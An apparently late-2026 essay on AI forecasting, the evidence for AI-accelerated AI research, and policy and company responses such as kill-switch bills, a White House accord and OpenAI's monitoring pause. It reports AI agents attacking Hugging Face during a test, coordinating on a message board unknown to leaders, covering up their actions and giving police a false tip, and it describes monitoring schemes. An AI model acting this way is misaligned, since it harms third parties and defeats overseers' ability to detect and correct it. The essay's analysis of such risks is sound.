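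The finding surprised many people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks people who look only at released models miss the acceleration because the companies' internal models are further ahead.

There are other explanations for at least part of the acceleration. Anthropic had been behind its rivals in some respects, and catching up is easier than leading. METR acknowledges that the company's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast, and that the index favours tasks with checkable answers. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.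 OpenAI's figures also show a smaller rise, of 17% compared with Anthropic's 90%. On OpenAI's version of a similar index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

Even if AI did cause the whole doubling, r might not be above 1. Giving every researcher a team of agents for the first time is a large, one-off increase in research effort. It would speed up progress even if r were 0.7, but progress would then begin to slow as ideas became harder to find. Progress with r above 1 would look similar at first, and the difference would show only over several more doublings.

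### Measuring the loop directly

To tell whether AI-driven software progress is accelerating or slowing, researchers would need to track it separately from the number of chips. One way is to record how much computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed standard. If each halving of that amount takes less time than the last while the chips available for research stay the same, software progress is accelerating. If each halving takes longer, it is slowing, even if products keep improving because companies buy more chips.

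A company could also measure the bottleneck by randomly assigning research teams to get more agents, more chips, both or neither, and comparing how much each team improved its training methods. The results would strongly support Erdil and Besiroglu if extra agents achieved little without extra chips, or Davidson and Eth if extra agents helped nearly as much without extra chips as with them. Such a trial would take up valuable research time, and results from small teams might not apply to a whole company, but it would be much more informative than asking staff how productive they feel.

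OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a simpler number that companies could share. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A score of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores and suggested that perplexity could inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

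Much of the better evidence already exists but is not public. Anthropic showed METR its records on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the use of computing power, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants slower AI development. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, so outsiders can't safely rely on the company's own summary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who complained that METR's report "is missing too much".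 Ajeya Cotra of METR, who fears that AI research by AI could soon produce systems able to overpower humanity, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

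## What each side forecast and how it has fared

People on both sides have put dates on their forecasts, and many of those dates have passed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed forecast, which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. Sceptics have made fewer checkable forecasts, though Gary Marcus publishes a list of predictions every year. A forecaster can be right about AI's capabilities but wrong about its economic effects or harms, so these need separate scores.

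*AI 2027* has a title that overstates its writers' confidence. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that they saw about an 80% chance of events going more slowly, so a small delay relative to the scenario would roughly match their expectations.

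### What AI would be able to do

The dates for most of the forecasts below have passed. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus quotes the Elon Musk forecast he was answering. The benchmark score comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. LeCun made his claim in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and Narayanan and Kapoor made theirs in their guide to AI as Normal Technology.

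| Forecast | Who and when | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text will never teach a language model that pushing a table also moves what is on it | LeCun, January 2022 | Wrong; chatbots could explain this by 2023 |
| AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Musk, April 2024 | Wrong for the end of 2025 |
| "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | Marcus, New Year 2025 | Right |
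| Agents "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable" | Marcus, New Year 2025 | Mostly right; coding agents did better than the rest |
| AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Amodei, March 2025 | Wrong; Anthropic put its own share at over 80% in May 2026 |
| Agents in mid-2025 "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable" | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Wrong; the best score was 74.5% |
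| AI researchers are "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | Doubtful since METR's report on Anthropic |

For 2025, the two sides made almost the same forecast about agents, and both were right. They disagreed about what would come next.

In *Six (or seven) predictions for AI 2026 from a Generative AI realist*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That is a good score, but many of the 17 were predictions that something already true would stay true, such as that language models would keep inventing facts and that copyright lawsuits would continue. The count also leaves out eight predictions he was less sure of. LeCun's broader claim that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence has no end date, so it could be disproved but never confirmed.

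AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded the scenario in February 2026. It divided actual progress on each measure by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. Counting every prediction equally raises it to 0.75, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. One measure, the length of coding tasks that agents can complete, scores 1.04 against what the group's 2025 model implied but 0.66 against the graph the group first published, which contained an error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the overall range had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 by August.

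The scenario's argument depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. Until the autumn, its authors judged that reality was well behind the scenario on this measure, but METR's October report on Anthropic changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

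That conclusion depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Since software accounts for about half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. METR's central estimate is higher than that. But at the low end of its range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast in total, and AI would account for 80% of the gain. AI alone would then make progress only 1.24 times as fast, which is about the scenario's figure for early 2026.

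The public evidence on task length is less favourable to *AI 2027*. One of the forecasting models behind it implied that by the end of 2026, agents would have an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. METR's highest figure for a public model is 27 hours, at a success rate of only 50%. The companies' internal models may do better.

### Dates that moved both ways

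The authors' own forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The milestone in this table is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The earlier medians come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
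|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November the team turned to a harder milestone, AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

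The press mostly noticed the shift to later dates. In January 2026 HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast for superintelligence to around 2034. Ten months later his team's forecast was back to 2027. These changes look less erratic given the uncertainty the forecasters stated all along. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

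A more serious problem is that the November evidence was far from what the forecasters expected. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion, so their new dates are very uncertain in both directions.

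### The ten tasks

In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a bet on the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). Marcus later bet Miles Brundage on whether AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. That bet reuses tasks from others Marcus had proposed but leaves out the physical ones, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

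The rules that Marcus and Brundage set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* are more favorable to AI than they look. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has had an AI do it. But ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count.

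Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage can lose two tasks and still win, so AI must manage at least one of these three. If it manages only one, it must also succeed at all seven other tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 85.5% chance of winning, according to the site's *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*. The discovery task has since looked more achievable. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the share should have been above 95%. The Riemann proof may not qualify, because Levent Alpöge guided the work for months.

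### Money, jobs and politics

The scenario's economic forecasts for the end of 2026 include $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for its leading company. Anthropic has already passed the revenue figure. Its securities filing of November 2 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and later gains have not raised it to the forecast $2.5 trillion.

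At least one forecaster on the fast side overestimated AI revenue. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found actual revenue well below that in spring 2026. By contrast, a group of forecasters whose predictions for 2025 appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. They also expected a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than any model achieved.

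Marcus admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI could raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation of over $150 billion. He then thought valuations might start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. His forecast that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of a bubble also looks poor, although he allowed that prices might rise first.

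The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In the scenario, AI has begun to take some jobs and create others by late 2026, and the market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". A team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found in payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, and that others blamed earlier overhiring by technology companies. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

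These figures fit the direction of the scenario, but they also fit much slower change. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". A rise of 1.6 points in graduate unemployment does not refute that. Change may be slow partly because checking AI's work is a bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it. So even if Amodei's 90% forecast had come true on time, the economic effect might have been modest.

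The scenario's political forecasts have been its weakest. It predicted that in mid-2026 China's leader would begin nationalising AI research and direct most new chips to one enormous site. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as a miss, because its authors would probably have heard if anything like it had happened. Kokotajlo's earlier record is similar. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he forecast chain-of-thought reasoning, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

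### Harm

*AI 2027* did not foresee how soon agents would break into another company, although its forecasters are often accused of exaggerating the danger. Its account of 2026 contains nothing like the July attack on Hugging Face. It did predict that by late 2025 OpenBrain's model would be a good hacker, would flatter its users and, in a few staged demonstrations, would hide evidence of failure. But it predicted that incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die, would have stopped. The forecasters list one possible counterexample, the 2025 episode in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

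Marcus's predictions of harm have a mixed record. In December 2022 he predicted deaths linked to chatbots, and reports of one followed in 2023. He also warned of AI-generated misinformation, which spread, though he says it has done less damage than he feared. At the start of 2025 he predicted, with low confidence, that generative AI might play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack that year. The Metaculus forecast for this was 19%. The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported that autumn arguably qualifies.

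Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the predicted manipulation of elections by AI did not happen. But some incidents did happen that nobody had predicted. The same October issue of *The Wire* describes Claude agents that submitted incomplete visa applications through a US government website and gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

None of this tests anyone's forecast of catastrophe. The forecasts with the nearest dates come from people who fear something much worse than what happened in July. Cotra expects agents to become capable of hiding a lasting operation inside an AI company by the end of February 2027, and Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet covers March to September.

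### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

Commentators' scores are hard to compare because each commentator chooses what to predict. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute between June and October 2022, avoided this problem by asking 169 superforecasters and specialists the same 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

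Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
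| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024 machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The forecasters were therefore not pessimistic about all new technology. Their four errors on AI shared one cause, the unusually fast improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be.

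Developments in mathematics have continued to surprise people. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, which is also a reason to be less impressed by Marcus's 16 out of 17. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat a rule that extended existing trends.

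### Why this says little about extinction

Participants' success in forecasting AI's progress does not show whose estimates of its dangers to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimate of any long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the least accurate quarter.

Part of the reason is that predicting AI progress and predicting whether people will control AI are different skills. For AI to cause extinction, people would have to build extremely capable AI and then fail to control it. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that people build such AI this century, and a 0.4% chance of extinction if they do. The combined estimate is 0.12%, the median among sceptics in the institute's follow-up study. If later events convince this forecaster that such AI is certain to arrive,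 the estimate rises only to 0.4%, while the concerned group's median was 20%. Nearly all the disagreement is about control, which an AI's performance at a mathematics olympiad does not test.

It also takes a very long time to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% per decade and another puts it at 0.01%. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and ten years without one would be almost no evidence for either forecast, because both gave that outcome at least a 99% chance.

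The superforecasters' errors, including the olympiad result, still weaken the argument, made by them or anyone else, that AI poses little danger because it will stay weak for decades. The next large set of tournament questions falls due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%.

### Forecasts now standing

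The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have led several well-known forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but on November 13, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he cited progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind. Later that month, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. His fellow founder Demis Hassabis said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" in October, according to The Free Press Journal.

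Executives who sell AI had already given early dates for AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling it "extremely clear" that AGI would come soon. Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, as he explained in his November debate with Kokotajlo.

| Forecast | Who and when | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| AI that might be able to escape, copy itself and evade detection | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | January 2027 |
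| Everyone will see that language models need replacing | LeCun, 2026 | Early 2027 |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus, late 2025 | End of 2027 |
| AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team without AI, probably in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 |
| 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Legg, November 2026 | End of 2027 |
| "Powerful AI" perhaps one or two years away | Amodei, January 2026 | January 2028 |
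| An automated AI researcher by March 2028, as a company goal | Altman, October 2025 | March 2028 |
| AGI "within the next couple years" | Brockman, spring 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| About a 20% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Erdil, November 2026 | End of 2028 |
| AGI in two to three years | Hassabis, October 2026 | October 2029 |
| AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Patel, November 2026 | 2030 |
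| Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 and after |

More of these forecasts will be resolved at the end of 2027 than on any other date, but the results may be disputed. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do roughly the mental work an ordinary person can. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, requires robust competence in unfamiliar situations and does not accept solved mathematical problems as proof of it. Legg and Marcus could therefore each claim to have been right about the same system.

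Even a clear result may change few minds. Erdil gives the explosion a 20% chance. If another forecaster gives it 80%, either outcome would favour one of them over the other by four to one. A reader who had trusted Erdil's judgement ten times as much as the other forecaster's would still lean towards him if the explosion happened.

Narrower tests would help more, because people could agree beforehand on what counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes two. Governments that had planned for a long wait should revise their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if AI systems do more than half of AI research.

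## How the dispute has shaped policy, company practice and research

Governments and companies have had to act before anyone could tell whether most of these forecasts were right. Under the measures they have adopted, developers are mainly expected to assess their own systems and report the results. Rules that would let a government halt a developer's work are still proposals, and companies' pauses so far have been voluntary.

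### Open letters, a summit and the first laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. The letter expressed a mild form of the moratorium view. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues said it ignored present harms, while Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. AI development "continued apace", according to The Straits Times, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, that year.

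The nonprofit Center for AI Safety followed in May with its one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement contained no particular policy proposal, so the heads of AI companies could sign it, and it probably made the subject easier for governments to raise. In July seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, complained to Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Biden then ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

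At Bletchley Park in England that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's more lasting results were Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), a smaller American counterpart, and the international report that Bengio chairs. Governments then became less interested in the danger. The Atlantic Council describes the Paris summit of February 2025 as a turn towards adopting AI, and Lawfare found that the G7's statement that year was almost exclusively about AI's benefits.

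The first big fight over a law was in California, over SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size even if nobody used them for anything risky. His objection is close to the normal-technology view that the danger lies in how people use AI.

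A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Anthropic endorsed. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law does not require audits or an off switch. Fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the law relies mainly on publicity. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (discussed in Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025, for the Carnegie Endowment), but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

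The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control, the fear at the centre of the dispute, as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign. Companies that did sign must now address in their compliance documents a concern once discussed mainly on forums and in a few research groups, whether or not their executives share it.

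### Two bills in Congress

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led lawmakers in Washington to return to the subject. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, disable a single ability, reduce a model's computing power or shut it down completely. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The Secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

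The bill combines ideas from opposing sides. It includes circuit breakers, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, and its list of triggers comes directly from research on misaligned agents. Several AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, support it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to do no more than the legal minimum.

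More fundamentally, the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside "structured testing". The July attack began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI could also have ended the runs at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realise that the board existed. As with Wiener's bottle factory, a faster switch would not have helped, because the operator did not know to use it.

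Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and put the moratorium view into law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, as MIRI's draft treaty would require.

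Some supporters of the Sanders bill work for companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the House from January, but Trump could veto anything they passed.

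The bill's definition of superintelligence would also cause trouble. According to the summary described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. MIRI fears systems far more capable than that. Taken literally, the definition could cover systems that already exist or soon will, so a court might have to settle the kind of question on which Legg and Marcus disagree.

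A third bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that barred stricter state laws. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

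### The White House accord

Trump spent much of September rejecting any restriction on AI. He called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". A week after that speech, on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. The signatories included Amodei, who wants a slowdown, and Zuckerberg and Huang, who oppose one (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord puts no limit on the pace of development, so they could all sign it.

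The one-page document describes four layers of oversight, which Kumari, in *US AI accord*, sets out:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

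On December 3 the companies accepted a December 31 deadline for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a timetable for the technical controls. They also accepted a January 31, 2027, deadline for putting minimum internal standards in place, and they "aim" to hold the first board review by then.

Critics call the accord weak. In it, the signatories say they "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a binding agreement. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord. Each may choose its own auditor and tests, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore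 receive a damning report a year after hiring its auditor and legally carry on as before.

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the accord with the promises of 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, says the Biden administration knew that pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks controls and audits now are far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sacks has a point about timing, but a treaty was not the only alternative to the accord, since Congress could turn the same four layers into law. According to the accord itself, this "may make sense" over time.

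The accord has had some effect. It committed a president who had dismissed the danger, and companies with very different views of it, to the idea that outsiders should check frontier models. It corresponds roughly to the first step of Amodei's plan and leaves out the other two. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at the beginning of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

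### What China says it wants

China says that people must keep control of AI and that the United States must not use safety to hold China back. On his September visit to the White House, President Xi Jinping said AI development should be "always under human control". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, summarises a Bloomberg report that, shortly before the visit, Beijing made substantive talks conditional on Washington first showing that American companies faced comparable requirements for safety, disclosure and auditing.

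This means US rules could also help diplomacy, which their American opponents rarely mention. China says it needs to see such rules before it will negotiate, so people who reject them because China would race ahead may be holding back talks. Beijing might find another excuse not to negotiate, but a voluntary accord does not convincingly meet its demand for requirements.

The September summit produced little more than a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for American and Chinese experts to meet. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything "because we're leading". Before the summit, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had recommended a modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). It aims for much less than a joint slowdown. China is meanwhile building support for its own institution,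 a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Most frontier companies have a safety framework, a document stating which abilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what protections it needs before going further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to write one. Frameworks are an early form of the pacing view. They appeal to people who disagree about timelines because a company has to slow down only if it builds a dangerous model.

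The thresholds for autonomy mostly concern AI that does AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "High" level, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. At its "Critical" level, AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy of the same period set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one at fitting roughly two years of AI progress into one year. Google DeepMind's framework also covers models that might be able to reason their way around human control.

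These numbers have mattered more since October, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A doubling is close to Anthropic's higher 2025 threshold but far below OpenAI's, so the same speed could meet Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the two companies and METR use different baseline periods, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

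Each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's first framework tracked model autonomy, including a model's ability to copy itself, but the 2025 version moved self-copying to a list of abilities for further study. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt. People who want a moratorium see these changes as proof that companies keep promises only until they conflict with their business interests. Defenders can answer that early thresholds were guesses and that companies should correct them. Both may be true, and when the company is the only judge, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has fixed a mistake or weakened a commitment.

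### The pauses of August

OpenAI's largest model delay came from a threshold for hacking, not autonomy. On August 7 the company decided that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

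OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and studied their behaviour. It also required new monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff who receive the most serious alerts cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

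OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved its monitors by studying the attack. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it reran the hacking test with the scaffold and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, which supports people who trust ordinary engineering. But Kahn points to Greenblatt's warning that the AI systems he used to analyse the July records often missed key details, which is a bad sign for a defence that relies on AI to monitor AI.

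The pause delayed Astra only briefly, and OpenAI began a limited release to businesses on September 3, according to Semafor. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour in the company's tests as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though nobody outside the company can say how much of that improvement came from the delay. Later that month, OpenAI stopped work on another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model often covered up its own actions.

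Other companies also slowed down without any agreement. Anthropic paused high-risk evaluations and some reinforcement learning. Meta delayed an AI agent called Muse, and according to The Indian Express, Zuckerberg cited the delay as evidence that companies will act on safety without demanding that rivals do the same. These examples give his claim limited support, but all the slowdowns were short, and each company could decide alone when to resume.

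### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. METR's October report on Anthropic's research shows what outsiders can reveal and how much a company can still remove.

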